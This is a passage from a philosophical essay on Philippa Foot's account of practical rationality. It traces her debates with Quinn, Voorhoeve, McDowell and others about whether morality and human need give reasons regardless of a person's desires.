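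However, the pattern alone cannot make the difference. Suppose a man turns on a radio because he wants the number of radios playing in his street to be even. He wants this so that it matches the number of parked cars, which he also tries to keep even, and he has felt this way for years. His desires are stable and fit together well, but we are no closer to seeing why he should turn on the radio. Lenman's man makes sense to us because he wants pleasure and friends. Lenman could accept this, since he says what we find desirable reflects what people typically want. Hume would have liked this answer, but it means the radio man's fault is being unlike other people, and Quinn thought the radio man lacked a reason however many people were like him.

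### Rationality without shame

Quinn's other argument is about people who, unlike the radio man, have harmful desires that we easily understand. In *Rationality and the Human Good* (1992), he distinguishes reason, a faculty that everyone has, from rationality, the excellence of that faculty.

Quinn's opponents, whom he calls neo-Humeans, think the goal of practical reason is to satisfy our desires as fully as possible, after we have corrected them for misinformation and wishful thinking. They hold that we can criticise a basic desire only if we cannot satisfy it along with our other desires, and a derived desire only if its object is a poor means to what we basically want. Quinn regards Hume as "the maverick" among them because Hume denied that actions or desires could be reasonable at all. Millgram reads the *Treatise* similarly.

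Suppose a nurse could persuade a confused old man to leave him his house, and nobody would find out. The nurse wants the house, cares nothing for the old man or his family, and would still feel this way after thinking it over calmly. If getting the house would best satisfy the nurse's desires, a neo-Humean has to say that rationality requires him to go ahead, not just that it permits him to, and that he would be reasoning badly if he failed to do so out of laziness.

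Most of us think of rationality as an excellence with a special authority. We can admit that a plan is ungenerous or unadventurous and still adopt it, but it is odd to say that we ought to adopt a plan that is irrational, all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* calls this the idea that rationality is a sort of master virtue. Quinn argues that this idea is hard to reconcile with the neo-Humean account. If the excellence with the most authority over our lives can require the nurse to cheat a dying man, so that he is at fault if he doesn't, it is hard to see why it counts as an excellence.

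A neo-Humean might answer that rationality is good for the person who has it, as the nurse will discover when he moves into his house. Quinn doubts that shameful gains make a life better. He cites Foot's example of Gustav Wagner, the deputy commander of a Nazi death camp, who was 68 when the authorities caught him. Wagner said that he would not be "the real loser" whatever happened next, because he had thoroughly enjoyed Brazil and had not thought about the past. Quinn suggests that when a man steals a car and enjoys driving it, the pleasure does not make his life more worth living, because he got it by stealing.

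This is harder to believe when the gain is life itself. Quinn mentions the philosopher James Griffin's discussion of people who save their lives by doing something shameful and then live well for many years. Unlike a thief, who can return the car, these people may have no acceptable way to give up what they gained. Quinn says most of us think that sincere regret, good works and the passage of time can make such a life worth having again. That seems humane, but it will not impress someone like Wagner. He would say that he had no regrets and that his years in Brazil were good, and a neo-Humean who judges his life by how well it satisfied his desires may have to agree.

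The neo-Humean can also deny that rationality has to be admirable. Good eyesight is an excellence even when it helps a burglar find the safe. Perhaps rationality is just skill at getting what we want, and people can use it well or badly. But the burglar doesn't use eyesight to decide whether to open the safe, whereas practical reason is supposed to guide our choices. Quinn points out that neo-Humeans want their theories to do so. The statistician Leonard Savage, for example, put the word "rational" in quotation marks, but he asked his readers to judge his maxims by whether they would try to follow them.

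Some neo-Humeans may be willing to give up this ambition. They can say that the nurse's plan is "rational" only in that it will get him what he wants. This is consistent, and it answers Quinn, but it weakens an argument that Foot used in 1972. She held that the amoralist is not irrational if he ignores morality, and inferred that morality by itself gives him no reason to act. If being rational means only being efficient, the inference fails, because an efficient man may overlook all sorts of reasons.

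Even so, the failure of that inference does not prove that the nurse has a reason to leave the old man alone. Quinn assumes that some excellence ultimately determines how we should live, and asks which account of rationality could make it that excellence. Perhaps there is no such excellence, and we have a number of virtues and skills, none of which has priority over all the others. Someone who thinks this will not feel pressed by Quinn's argument to change his theory of reasons.

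### Foot's diagnosis

Foot did take Quinn's challenge seriously. In a lecture she published in 1995 as *Does Moral Subjectivism Rest on a Mistake?*, she returned to Ayer, Stevenson and Hare, her targets in the 1950s, and called them all subjectivists. Hare protested in *Off on the Wrong Foot* that he was neither a subjectivist nor a noncognitivist, and doubted whether she had fully understood him.

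The subjectivists began from Hume's observation, which Foot accepted, that morality serves to produce and prevent action. They inferred that someone who makes a moral judgement must be expressing a feeling or an intention, since merely stating a fact would not move him. Foot thinks practical rationality offers a better explanation. If it is part of practical rationality not to cheat people, someone who sees that a plan would cheat the old man has already seen a reason not to carry it out. The judgement guides action because of what it is about, so we need not suppose that it also expresses a feeling or an intention.

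Foot could not say this before because she had assumed that reasons depend on what an agent wants or on his own interests. In 1958–59 she therefore tried to show that justice benefits the just. In 1972 she gave this up but kept the assumption, and concluded that some people have no reason to be just. In a passage from the 1995 essay that appears in *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she says her critics were right to accuse her of insisting that right and wrong are objective while "reintroducing subjectivity at the level of rationality". She had held that torture is wicked as a matter of fact, but that whether a torturer has any reason to stop depends on his desires.

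Quinn suggested a solution. In the 2002 interview that Voorhoeve published in *The Grammar of Goodness* (2009), Foot says that modern philosophers had more or less assumed that they should start with a theory of rationality, such as the maximum satisfaction of desires. They then tried to show that even the greatest self-sacrifice could be rational, but she says nobody succeeded. Quinn's question made her think that they had the order wrong, and that "rationality must pass the test of morality". On this view, if a theory implies that the nurse would be rational to cheat the old man, we should reject the theory.

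Foot thought that we already treat other kinds of foolishness this way. A student who misses her final exam to finish a video game is foolish, even if she wants to finish the game more than anything else at that moment. We don't withdraw the criticism because it conflicts with a theory on which all reasons come from present desires. In a passage from 2001 that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, Foot says we "hang onto the evaluation and shape our theory of reasons accordingly".

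According to *The Natural*, Philosophy Experiments' account of an interview with Foot, she describes goodness as a necessary condition of practical rationality. It is not sufficient, since a kind man who sets off to visit a friend in hospital without finding out which hospital is still a poor practical reasoner. Foot claims that the nurse would also be a poor practical reasoner, however well he planned his fraud.

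The obvious objection is that Foot has won by definition. The nurse asks why he should care about justice, and Foot replies that he is irrational because rationality, as she understands it, includes caring about justice. A gang member could likewise say that rationality must pass the test of loyalty to the gang. Lenman admires this part of the essay but thinks it may establish less than Foot wants. Perhaps our idea of reasons partly expresses the moral commitments we happen to have, in which case people with very different commitments would have a different idea of reasons.

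Gavin Lawrence's "The Rationality of Morality", published in a 1995 collection in Foot's honour, helps to show what the reversal does achieve. Lawrence separates a formal from a substantive notion of practical reason. In the formal sense, to act rationally is to do whatever there is most reason to do. A substantive theory specifies which considerations are reasons. Similarly, everyone at a school can agree to appoint the best candidate before deciding whether that is the candidate with the highest marks.

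Given Lawrence's distinction, "it is rational to satisfy your desires" is a substantive claim, as open to question as "it is rational to be just", even though it sounds like a definition of "rational". Foot's amoralist in 1972 seemed to have reason on his side until someone proved otherwise, because she had built a substantive theory into her definition of irrational action. Without that theory in the definition, he has to argue for his view like everyone else. The formal notion of rationality doesn't favour Foot either, since it has no specific connection to justice, and a gang member can use it to recommend loyalty. She needs a further reason to think that it is rational to be just, and she thought that prudence provided one.

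### The smoker who wants to be well dressed

Voorhoeve was not persuaded. He asked what good it would do to call a "cool calculating man" irrational if the man cares nothing for morality and never will. Foot conceded that "irrational" might not be quite the right word, but she still thought the man was defective because he fails to recognise and act on something that is a reason.

Foot then asked Voorhoeve about a young smoker who says he doesn't care whether he gets lung cancer in twenty years. Voorhoeve said it would depend on the smoker's attitude to the future and on whether he was consistent. So she changed the example to a smoker who cares about being well dressed at 40, but not about his health at 40. Voorhoeve admitted that although this man was consistent, he might be failing to recognise something he should.

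When Foot asked where that "should" came from, Voorhoeve suggested that it is normal to care about one's health. He soon withdrew the suggestion because people can rationally pursue unusual things, perhaps including a life devoted to style. He agreed that he was undecided.

Foot chose a good example. The man is already planning what he will wear at 40, so a Humean can't say that the future simply doesn't matter to him. He also differs from Parfit's man, who ignores pain because of the day it falls on, since clothes and lungs really are different things to care about. A Humean will object that he can't enjoy a good suit if smoking has killed him or put him in hospital. But we can suppose he knows that smoking will leave him short of breath for the rest of his life and still perfectly able to wear a suit. Then he is not choosing poor means to what he wants, so if he is making a mistake, it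 is about what is worth caring about.

Foot argues that most people want to call someone silly for ignoring his future well-being, but that they cannot stop there. She says it is "very hard" to find a basis for practical rationality that includes prudence and leaves out justice and charity. Someone who resists her argument must accept either that ignoring one's future well-being is not contrary to reason, or that rationality involves more than what a person cares about. If he accepts the second, he will have trouble explaining why rationality doesn't also involve other people's good.

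Voorhoeve suggested that a man's future desires are still connected with his own projects, whereas the pursuit of goodness may not be. At 40 the smoker will himself want to climb the stairs without pausing. This difference would explain why he should stop smoking but need not buy food for the old woman next door.

As with tomorrow's hunger, however, the smoker already knows that the lungs will be his, and it makes no difference to him. If we tell him that a desire he doesn't yet have, and doesn't care about having, can give him a reason, he may wonder why the old woman's desires can't do the same. Parfit made a related point in *Reasons and Persons*. People who think rationality is about self-interest say it doesn't matter when a desire occurs, but it matters a great deal whose it is. Parfit thought this left them open to attack both from moralists, who ask why it should matter whose desire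 it is, and from people who care only about what they want now, who ask why the time shouldn't matter too.

In a note to the 1995 essay, Foot imagines rational beings who cannot think calmly about their own future. They might have invented a "buddy system", in which each has someone else to look out for him. Human beings would find this very inconvenient, she says, except in bringing up small children. Among these beings, someone who made no plans for his own old age would be no worse at practical reasoning than his neighbours, but someone who forgot about his buddy would be. If such beings are possible, prudence is part of human rationality because of how human beings live and what they need, not simply because of what reason is. People need one another's help as well as their own foresight. Foot later built her account of natural goodness on this idea.

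Her opponents can accept the story and explain it differently. Each of these beings presumably wants someone to look after him, so the system serves what they want. The example shows that looking after oneself is not the only way rational beings could arrange things. Foot would have to rely on her account of need to show that one of them would have a reason to help his buddy even if he didn't care about his buddy or the system.

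Foot also says that we need no special explanation of why people take care of their future, only of why some do not. A man who gives up smoking may just know that it is silly to disregard his future without a special reason. Lenman replies that we would also look for an explanation if a young man reached 25 without any interest in sex, yet nobody concludes from this that ordinary sexual desire is the recognition of a reason. We ask for explanations of what is unusual. Lenman is right that the need for an explanation proves nothing here, but the question remains why anyone who calls the smoker silly should think better of the nurse.

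Voorhoeve also worried that Foot's way of talking sounded like preaching. Foot agreed that it was, and said that some preaching is good. A preacher might be right that a fashionable congregation were living superficial lives, although he probably should not tell them so. This is a sensible reply, because a remark can be tactless and true, but Foot still has to explain what would make the preacher right.

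### Turning the argument round

Foot's argument shows, at most, that either prudence and justice both give us reasons regardless of our desires, or neither does. She starts from the claim that the smoker is silly and concludes that the nurse is defective too. A follower of Hume can start instead with the nurse, who has no desire that honesty would serve and so, he thinks, no reason to be honest. If nothing separates prudence from justice, he will conclude that the smoker has no reason to stop.

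Bernard Williams had already accepted this about the patient who has no interest in his health. On his view, we are usually right to call smokers silly, and are wrong only about the rare person who would still not care after thinking it over. The conviction Foot relies on comes from our experience of ordinary smokers, and we may be mistaken to extend it to someone few of us have ever met.

A Humean who gives up prudence because he can't find a basis for it that excludes justice might also have to give up the requirement to take the means to our ends, since someone may ask him for a basis that supports this requirement but not prudence. He can answer that the man who means to count the north lawn but stays in bed is at odds with himself, whereas the well-dressed smoker is not. Finlay, and Hume as Millgram reads him, would reject even the means-end requirement, but a moderate Humean can keep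 it without also accepting prudence.

The argument from prudence therefore works against Foot's 1972 position, and against the many people who think it is plainly irrational to ruin one's own health but not to ruin someone else's. It doesn't refute a Humean who is prepared to say that neither is irrational. That position has implications that are hard to accept. *Philippa Foot a Snapshot*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, illustrates this with the philosopher Valerie Tiberius's admission that, on her account of wisdom, which starts from what people care about, someone could be wise and still be more upset by a hole in her dress than by children starving nearby. Hume accepted something worse, that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Most people will find it harder to accept that the smoker, who gains only cigarettes by ruining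 his lungs, has no reason to protect them. Foot can count this in her favour, but to show that the Humean is mistaken, and not just willing to believe something few others can, she has to explain why a person's own health or a neighbour's hunger gives a reason to someone who cares about neither.

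## Foot's account of practical reason and human need, 2001–2004

Foot looked for this explanation in what human beings need. *Natural Goodness* (2001), her only monograph, begins with remarks about plants and animals, such as that an oak has weak roots or an owl sees badly at night. Nobody thinks these remarks express our feelings about the tree or the bird. Foot argues that we judge a cruel or imprudent person in the same general way, by what creatures of their kind need to live as they do. She told Philosophy Experiments that natural goodness is "what any living thing needs for its particular life".

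### Humans have 32 teeth

Foot took her starting point from Michael Thompson, a graduate student of hers in Los Angeles, who had found it in Anscombe's work. It concerns seemingly simple sentences such as "Humans have 32 teeth," whose meaning is hard to state. Foot told Voorhoeve that this sentence can't mean that all humans have 32 teeth, or even that most do, since very few of us have a full set. But it must mean more than that some do.

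The sentence also differs from a statistic. If 60 per cent of the households in a town have a car and 60 per cent have a dog, most have each, but as few as 20 per cent may have both. Statements about the cat can always be combined. If cats have four legs and cats have whiskers, then cats have four legs and whiskers. If we keep adding such statements, we end up describing an animal with no missing teeth, torn ears or bad kidneys. The description is a true account of the cat even if no actual cat fits it.

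In *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, Thompson argues that we rely on such statements even when we describe a single creature. A bacterium reproduces by dividing, whereas a cell dividing inside a condor is part of the bird's growth or maintenance. To tell which is happening, we have to know what sort of creature it is and how such creatures live. Thompson calls this characteristic way of living a life form, and a full set of true statements about it a natural history.

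A natural history also gives us a standard for individuals. If cats have four legs and this cat has three, it has a defect. Thompson says this judgement is no more suspicious than the plain description of the cat, because that description already relies on our knowledge of cats.

The standard for judging a living thing doesn't depend on what we like. A gardener can admit that the dandelion in his lawn has excellent roots, and want it dead for that reason. A follower of Hume could accept this too, since calling the roots excellent gives the gardener no reason to preserve them. So Foot still has to explain how such judgements could bear on what anyone has reason to do.

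### Oddities and defects

A creature can differ from the rest of its kind without being defective. Foot compares the blue tit, a small garden bird with a patch of blue on its head, with the peacock. As far as she knows, the patch has no function in the blue tit's life, so a blue tit without one is unusual but not defective. A peacock needs his bright tail to attract a mate, so a drab tail is a defect.

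A peacock's tail "plays a part" in its life, a phrase from *Natural Goodness* quoted in McCarthy's *Foot's Natural Goodness and the Good of Nature* (2002). In plants and animals, a feature plays a part if it helps with growth, self-maintenance, defence or reproduction. We can therefore work out a standard in two steps. First we say what happens in the life of the species, for example that peacocks mate. Then we say how they do this, which is by displaying a coloured tail. A peacock without a coloured tail is defective in that respect.

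By this test, Anscombe's example of teeth is a poor one. Voorhoeve pointed out that people manage well with fewer than 32. Foot admitted that she had better examples, but added that people usually lose teeth through decay or accidents, so a missing tooth still has some connection with ill health.

We apply the standard to the life of the species, not to each occasion. Levy (2009) observes that a slow deer is defective even if a swift deer is the one that ends up in the trap on a particular day. Similarly, Foot says that a lion without fierceness might do better in a zoo but would still be defective, because lions do not generally live in cages. When a species' way of life changes gradually, she doesn't think it matters exactly when we start judging its members differently. Foxes that move into towns, for example, need less speed because they can get food without it.

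A defect does not have to harm the creature that has it. Levy gives the example of honeybees, which normally dance to show one another where they have found nectar. A bee that fed well but never danced might live as long as any other, but she would be defective because bees depend on one another for food.

### What people need from one another

Anscombe supplied the idea that connects all this with morality. Following Aristotle, she said that a thing is necessary, in one common sense of the word, if some good depends on it. Plants need water in this sense because their lives depend on it. It isn't logically necessary that they get water, nothing forces it to happen, and plenty of them go without it and die.

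Foot uses this idea to explain promises. People constantly need others to do things for them, often later and without supervision. They can't usually rely on physical force, and their affection doesn't extend to everyone they deal with. A practice of promising lets one person bind another's will, as long as people treat a promise as a reason to do what they said they would. So people need others to keep their promises, and Foot concludes that someone who makes promises and thinks nothing of breaking them has a natural defect.

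Foot extends this to rights. In a passage that The Philosophers' Magazine quotes, she says we could not live as we do if a stranger who found us asleep thought it all right to kill us, or to take the tools we need for the next day's work. We would have to guard our tools all night and would be too tired to use them in the morning. She told Voorhoeve that no one could seriously claim a right not to be annoyed, because not being annoyed doesn't matter that much in human life.

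Foot now has to show only that human beings need justice, not that each person needs to be just for his own sake, as she tried to show in 1959. Peter Geach had made the point in 1977, when he wrote that men need virtues as bees need stings, even though an individual bee may die by stinging.

Foot can also use this account to criticize Hume's sensible knave, who lives on other people's honesty as the idle bee lives on the other bees' dances. She can call him defective without showing that he would be happier if he reformed. But he may not mind being a defective human being, just as the gardener doesn't mind spoiling a fine dandelion. Foot can't answer him by comparing him with bees, because bees, unlike him, don't ask why they should do their part.

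### What people see as good

Human beings do ask such questions, and Foot says that this makes a "sea change" in how we evaluate them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she says that animals go for the good thing that they see, while human beings "go for what they see as good". A hungry dog that sees a sausage goes for it. A hungry woman may want the sausage just as much, but she can treat the fact that it belongs to somebody else, or that she has given up meat, as a reason to leave it alone.

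Because people act on a view of what is good, we can judge them by that view as well as by what they do. Foot gives the example of alcohol. She thinks animals with a taste for it and a steady supply would probably drink themselves to death. People can know what alcohol does to them and control their craving, so they need temperance, a virtue that animals could not have. Foot asked Voorhoeve why a person's need for temperance should be different in kind from a deer's need for swiftness.

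One difference between temperance and swiftness that matters to Foot is that we blame people for their vices but don't blame a deer for being slow. She can explain this because she thinks vices are defects of the will, that is, of how a person recognises and responds to reasons. A man who is too weak to lift his neighbour out of a ditch has only a physical defect, but one who sees no reason to try has a defective will. Foot disliked calling all defects of the will "moral", because the word suggests that they all concern other people, when a man who never looks after himself also has a defective will.

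The difference between humans and other living things also affects what counts as good for us. Foot says that being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, as it would be in an owl. But someone who chooses not to have them hasn't necessarily chosen badly, because "human good is not the same as plant or animal good". If our good consisted in surviving and having descendants, as a plant's more or less does, Foot would have to say that a nun or a contentedly childless couple had gone wrong. People, unlike owls, can have good reasons to remain childless, such as work that would leave them no time for a family.

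Human good is harder to define, and Foot admitted to Voorhoeve that she found the idea difficult. She suggested approaching it through deprivation. In a 1977 essay on euthanasia, she had listed some basic goods without which life may no longer be a good to the person living it. They include not having to work far beyond one's strength, the support of a family or community, being able to more or less satisfy one's hunger, hopes for the future, and being able to lie down to rest at night. Almost anybody would recognise a life without any of these as a bad one.

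But we don't arrive at this list by studying what helps people survive and reproduce, since a slave may live long and have many children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, readers who think Foot based her account on a morally neutral, biological idea of flourishing have misunderstood her. The comparison with plants and animals therefore shows how a standard can depend on the life of a species, but we have to rely on our own judgement of human life to say what the human standard is. Biologists and philosophers of biology have also questioned whether species supply such standards at all.

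Voorhoeve asked why the standard should come from the species, when people in different societies live so differently. Foot was willing to be "very permissive" about this. She accepted that some requirements vary with technology and social conditions, and thought it an advantage of her approach that moral norms need not be the same for everyone. But she thought everyone needs courage, because people everywhere face danger and loss, and that everyone needs temperance and wisdom too.

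### Several kinds of reason

On Foot's final account, a practically rational person recognises and acts well on the various kinds of reason that human beings have. A neighbour's need is a reason to help him, having made a promise is a reason to keep it, and my future health is a reason to look after myself. Wanting something can also be a reason. McCarthy quotes Foot's example of someone who plans a trip to India because she would like to see the Taj Mahal. Foot also counts family and friendship as separate sources of reasons, so a man who visits his sister in hospital doesn't need to think of her as one needy person among others.

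None of these reasons has to get its force from another, so the neighbour's hunger is now a reason even for a man who doesn't care about her. Voorhoeve asked what connects a skill like choosing effective means with something as different as recognising what matters. Foot answered that human beings need both, so a defect in either is a defect in practical rationality.

Foot denies that moral reasons must always outweigh other reasons on such a view. In *Rationality and Goodness* (2004), her last published essay, she says that people who call moral considerations "overriding" are confused. A moral consideration is a fact that counts for or against doing something, for example that somebody has made a promise or that a statement would be a lie. Other facts may count for more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Foot thought that a soldier in enemy hands may lie to save himself, and that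 a trivial promise may give way to an unexpected chance to do something one has always longed to do.

It may be rational to break a promise, but Foot thinks it is never rational to do something that really is shameful. These claims are consistent because the second is about what is shameful once everything has been considered. A man who sails to Antarctica and keeps your umbrella for a few months hasn't done anything shameful, but he would have if he had kept your insulin.

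Foot offers no method for weighing reasons of different kinds. A desire-based theory has at least the beginnings of one, since it can compare how strongly a person wants different things. Foot relies instead on wisdom, which she told Voorhoeve was "absolutely the same" as practical rationality. She gave the example of someone who thinks being fashionable is the most important thing in life. She said we should look at how he would spend his time and what friends he would make, and remember that people on their deathbeds sometimes say they wasted their lives on things that didn't matter. She admitted that she hadn't taken this very far.

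Foot's account is fairly favourable to Rawls's grass-counter. He enjoys counting, which gives him a reason to count. He would show a defective will if he heard a child fall into the pond and finished counting his row before helping. A man who could enjoy friendship and music but gave them up to count grass might be misjudging what they are worth. But Rawls's man can enjoy nothing else, so Foot could call him unlucky without finding fault with his reasoning.

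### The farm boy

In *Rationality and Goodness*, Foot tested her account on the real case of a young man known only as a farm boy from the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia that Hitler had annexed in 1938. A court had condemned him and a friend, Gustave G., to death for refusing to join the SS. On 3 February 1944, he wrote to his parents that he was going to die. He said that he and his friend would both rather die than stain their consciences, and that he knew what the SS had to do. Foot found the letter in *Dying We Live*, a collection of last messages from people who had resisted the Nazis. She asked whether his choice was rational, and on what theory we could show that it was.

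A desire-based theory seems to explain easily why the condemned man's choice was rational, since he says that he would rather die. Foot thinks this is too quick. If we call his choice rational simply because he made it, we would have to say the same of any choice. The alternative is to suppose that he no longer wanted to live or feared hanging, which is hardly believable. She remarks that if moral judgement does "silence" opposing desires, as McDowell thought, it doesn't do so by making them disappear.

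This argument is not quite fair to her opponents. They can say that the boy still wanted to live but wanted even more not to take part in atrocities. Foot herself had explained the loyalty of the defenders of Leningrad in much the same way in 1972. Her opponents can also call some choices irrational, since a person can act against what he would want after sound deliberation. The more serious difficulty for a desire-based theory concerns people with different desires. Suppose a boy on the next farm knew just as well what the SS did and felt some disgust, but wanted to live more than he wanted to stay out of it. On such a theory, he would have had most reason to join, and he would have been irrational to refuse.

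A self-interest theory does worse. Its defenders can point out that a man who joins the SS may suffer terrible remorse or lose his capacity for innocent pleasures. Foot accepts that these are real losses, but she detects "special pleading" in the claim that they must always be large enough to make refusal in his interest. Whether remorse would have ruined the boy's life is a question of fact, and some people who did such things were untroubled afterwards. By refusing, he lost every good that the rest of his life could have brought him.

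On Foot's theory, what the SS did to people was a reason for the boy not to join, and it would have been a reason for his neighbour too, however little the neighbour cared. The boy's wish to live was a good reason to join, and he could choose rationally without losing that wish. But in this case the reasons against joining were stronger, so Foot doesn't need to find a hidden benefit to him to explain why refusing was rational.

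Foot also argues from the word "should". The boy was in effect telling himself that he shouldn't join, and people use "should" to speak of what there is reason to do. In 1972 she had compared the moral "should" with the club secretary's, but she now says this obviously can't explain moral judgements. The boy was deciding what to do, all things considered, not reporting a rule. A defender of her 1972 view could reply that this shows what the boy thought he had reason to do, and that a devoted club member might use "should" in the same way.

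Foot still relies mainly on the reversal she learnt from Quinn. If a theory makes the boy's choice look doubtful, she says, that counts against the theory. Many readers will agree that he acted rationally, but fewer may agree that the neighbour who joined because he was terrified of hanging acted irrationally, as Foot's view seems to imply. She could reply that the neighbour acted badly and against the weight of reasons, but that we should be slow to blame him because most of us might have done the same.

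Foot addresses a "moral doubter", who is sure that justice is a virtue but worries whether it is rational to be just when that means losing everything. She sets aside Thrasymachus, who denies that justice is a virtue. The farm boy's example can therefore reassure someone who already admires him, but it gives someone who thinks he was a fool no new reason to reconsider.

### The Wests and the idea of benefit

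Foot thought that wicked people who enjoy their lives posed a serious challenge to her view. If happiness is the human good, and some people find it in cruelty, then cruelty would seem to be good for them.

She discussed this with Voorhoeve using the case of Frederick and Rosemary West, an English couple who abused and murdered children. Would someone who helped them escape detection, so that they could go on getting their horrible pleasures, have benefited them? Foot says "Surely not!" To benefit people is to do something for their good, so if prolonging these pleasures doesn't benefit the Wests, the pleasures are no part of their good. When we say that happiness is the human good, we must therefore mean a kind of happiness that excludes the enjoyment of evil. Foot describes it as the enjoyment of good things, meaning those that an innocent will would aim at.

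The obvious objection is that Foot has built goodness into happiness, so that the wicked are unhappy by definition. She does not deny that the Wests might have been happy in an ordinary sense. She calls happiness a "protean" concept and claims only that one of our several ideas of it excludes evil. In *Natural Goodness* she had said something similar about other condemned opponents of the Nazis, that they sacrificed their happiness in one sense but not in another, because they could not have been happy if they had given in.

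Our idea of benefit may not work as Foot says. Perhaps we hesitate to say that the accomplice benefited the Wests because "he benefited them" sounds like praise, and what he did was appalling. A dentist who treats Frederick West's toothache plainly benefits him, however wicked West is. Foot can agree, since an innocent person also wants to be free of toothache. She claims only that West gains nothing when someone helps him to enjoy another person's pain. Many people will share this judgement, but someone who thinks that pleasure is always good for the person who feels it will not, and the example gives him little reason to change his mind.

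Some of Foot's defenders have tried to support the claim from her account of living things. Micah Lott argues in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* that what is good for a living thing cannot be separated from what makes it good as a member of its kind. If so, the Wests' cruelty could not be good for them, because it makes them bad human beings. Foot's own example of the lion is difficult for this view, because a lack of fierceness makes it a worse lion but might help it in the zoo. Lott could answer that a caged lion is already badly off, and that being tame only makes its captivity easier to bear. A corresponding answer for the Wests is less clear, unless we already accept that their way of life was bad for them.

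Losing this argument would do less damage to Foot's later view than to her 1959 view, which a single happy villain would have refuted. On the later view, the suffering of the Wests' victims was a reason for the Wests to stop, whether or not stopping would have made them happier.

### Bad wants that make sense

Foot now rejects the Humean view for human beings. She thinks someone who wants to torment others for its own sake, and treats their pain as a reason to go on, has a defect in his practical reason, even if his desires are coherent and he has no false beliefs about what he is doing. A passing wish to hit someone need not be a defect, since a person can have the wish and give it no weight.

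Foot's theory is about what there is reason to want, and it doesn't imply that bad wants are unintelligible. We understand what the Wests wanted, and we could hardly condemn them for it if we didn't. By contrast, Anscombe's man who wants a saucer of mud and can say nothing in its favour baffles us, but he may treat other people well. Foot's theory also doesn't settle what counts as a moral view. A person could hold a recognisably moral but mistaken view, such as that it is a duty to join the SS, and show a defective will by acting on it.

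The Philosophers' Magazine explains that, for Foot, we already need some idea of what counts as acting well in order to see someone as acting at all. If I disagree with you about a moral question, I have to assume that you generally respond to moral reasons. This resembles Davidson's point about interpreting the woman with the umbrella. Even if Foot's claim is right, it limits only how much of a person's conduct could be unreasonable, and doesn't show that any particular want is impossible.

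Foot is talking about human reason, not reason as such, though Thompson thinks she didn't make this clear enough. He sees no contradiction in a species whose members want various things by nature and use reason only to get them. Hume's account would be true of such creatures, and it would be no defect in them to ignore justice. According to Thompson, the claim Foot has to deny is that every possible reasoning creature must be like this. He considers that claim extraordinarily strong, as strong as Kant's claim that every rational being must recognise the moral law.

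The dispute is then about what human beings are like. Thompson says that Foot can appeal to appearances, since we constantly tell people that a choice is foolish or unfair without first finding out what they want. Once we see that such judgements could be true of some creatures, he argues, we need a reason to think they are false of us. A Humean will reply with the reason that people who care about fairness, and who need others to be fair, would talk this way whether or not the judgements were true.

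Thompson doesn't think Foot could defeat this reply by collecting more facts about human life. In his view, justice is a reason for human beings partly because they generally treat it as one, and we know this from the inside, as people who reason in this way. He therefore says that our confidence in such reasons must at some level be "groundless", and that Foot often seems to offer a justification where she should have said that none was needed. If he is right, human need can explain why justice matters in a life like ours, but it can't prove this to someone who views human beings from the outside and sees only creatures trying to get what they want.

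## Must a rational agent care about human need? Objections and replies, 1995–2026

Foot thought that we can see why there is reason to be just once we understand what human beings need from one another. John McDowell doubted that facts of this kind could settle what a creature able to think about them has reason to do. He used a story about a wolf to explain why in "Two Sorts of Naturalism", an essay in the 1995 collection in Foot's honour.

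### The wolf that acquired reason

Wolves hunt in packs, so by Foot's standard a wolf that eats its share without joining the hunt is defective, like a honeybee that never dances. An ordinary wolf doesn't ask why it should join in. McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason and can therefore think of alternatives, such as lying in the shade while the others run down a deer and then sharing the meat. If told that wolves need to hunt together, it can agree and still ask why it should join them.

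McDowell points out that a statement about what a species needs may not be true of every member. Similarly, humans have 32 teeth, but it doesn't follow that any particular human has 32. So a wolf that could reason couldn't infer that he needs to hunt from "wolves need to hunt together" and "I am a wolf".

Once the wolf can reason, he may well still hunt, but only if he decides to. Hlobil and Nieswandt, in *Foot without Achilles' Heel*, quote McDowell's remark that with the onset of reason "the nature of the species abdicates" from its authority over the individual animal. Less attractive appeals to nature lack that authority too. If a cynic told the wolf that all wolves are selfish at heart, the wolf could ask why he should be selfish.

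McDowell accepted that there are reasons to be virtuous, but thought they need no support from zoology. In his view, a good upbringing gives people a "second nature" through which they notice reasons that others miss. But his story leaves Foot with a dilemma. If a fact about the species gives each member a reason, she has to explain how it does so for someone who can step back and question it. If we work out what is worth doing by reason alone, human nature seems to add nothing, because we would consult it only after deciding which parts of it matter.

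### "What does it matter to me what species I belong to?"

Foot raised this question in *Natural Goodness* through an imagined objector, and many critics thought she had no answer. Amy Lara, whom Hlobil and Nieswandt quote, argues that someone with no virtuous motives could fully understand why human beings need the virtues and still be unmoved. Lara says that to persuade this person, Foot must add either that it is good for flourishing people to exist or that each of us has a duty to become one. Being good of one's kind doesn't seem to be enough, since we can judge land mines defective and also think they should be defective.

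Hlobil and Nieswandt reply that Foot claimed we have reason to aim at what a good human being aims at, such as keeping faith with people, and never claimed that anyone ought to aim at being a good human being. If a colleague helped me to get a job, his help is my reason to thank him. If someone asks why help calls for thanks, Foot can answer by describing how people depend on one another. That answer explains why his help is a reason, but I don't also need to thank him for the sake of the human life form.

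They compare the critics' demand to a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. A tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles writes down, as a further premise, that the conclusion follows. When Achilles does so, the tortoise asks him to add another premise, that the conclusion follows from all of those, and so on for ever. A rule of reasoning therefore can't always be one more premise. Similarly, if the wolf won't act on any reason until he has a further reason to act on it, nothing we tell him will be enough.

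Foot's own answer is that a sceptic who asks why he should do what a good person does may be asking either of two questions. He may want to know what is wrong with breaking promises, for example, and we can tell him. Or he may want to know why he should do what is good at all. Foot thinks the second question amounts to asking for a reason to be rational, and that there is nothing left for him to ask.

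In *Ethical Naturalism and the Guise of the Good*, Ometto objects that Foot's argument skips a step. Foot relies on the guise of the good, the idea that people act for what they see as good, but she simply assumes that this good is the same as the natural goodness of a human being. The wolf in the shade sees something good in dozing, so he satisfies the guise of the good as well as any hunter does. Foot would need a further argument to show that he has the wrong good in view.

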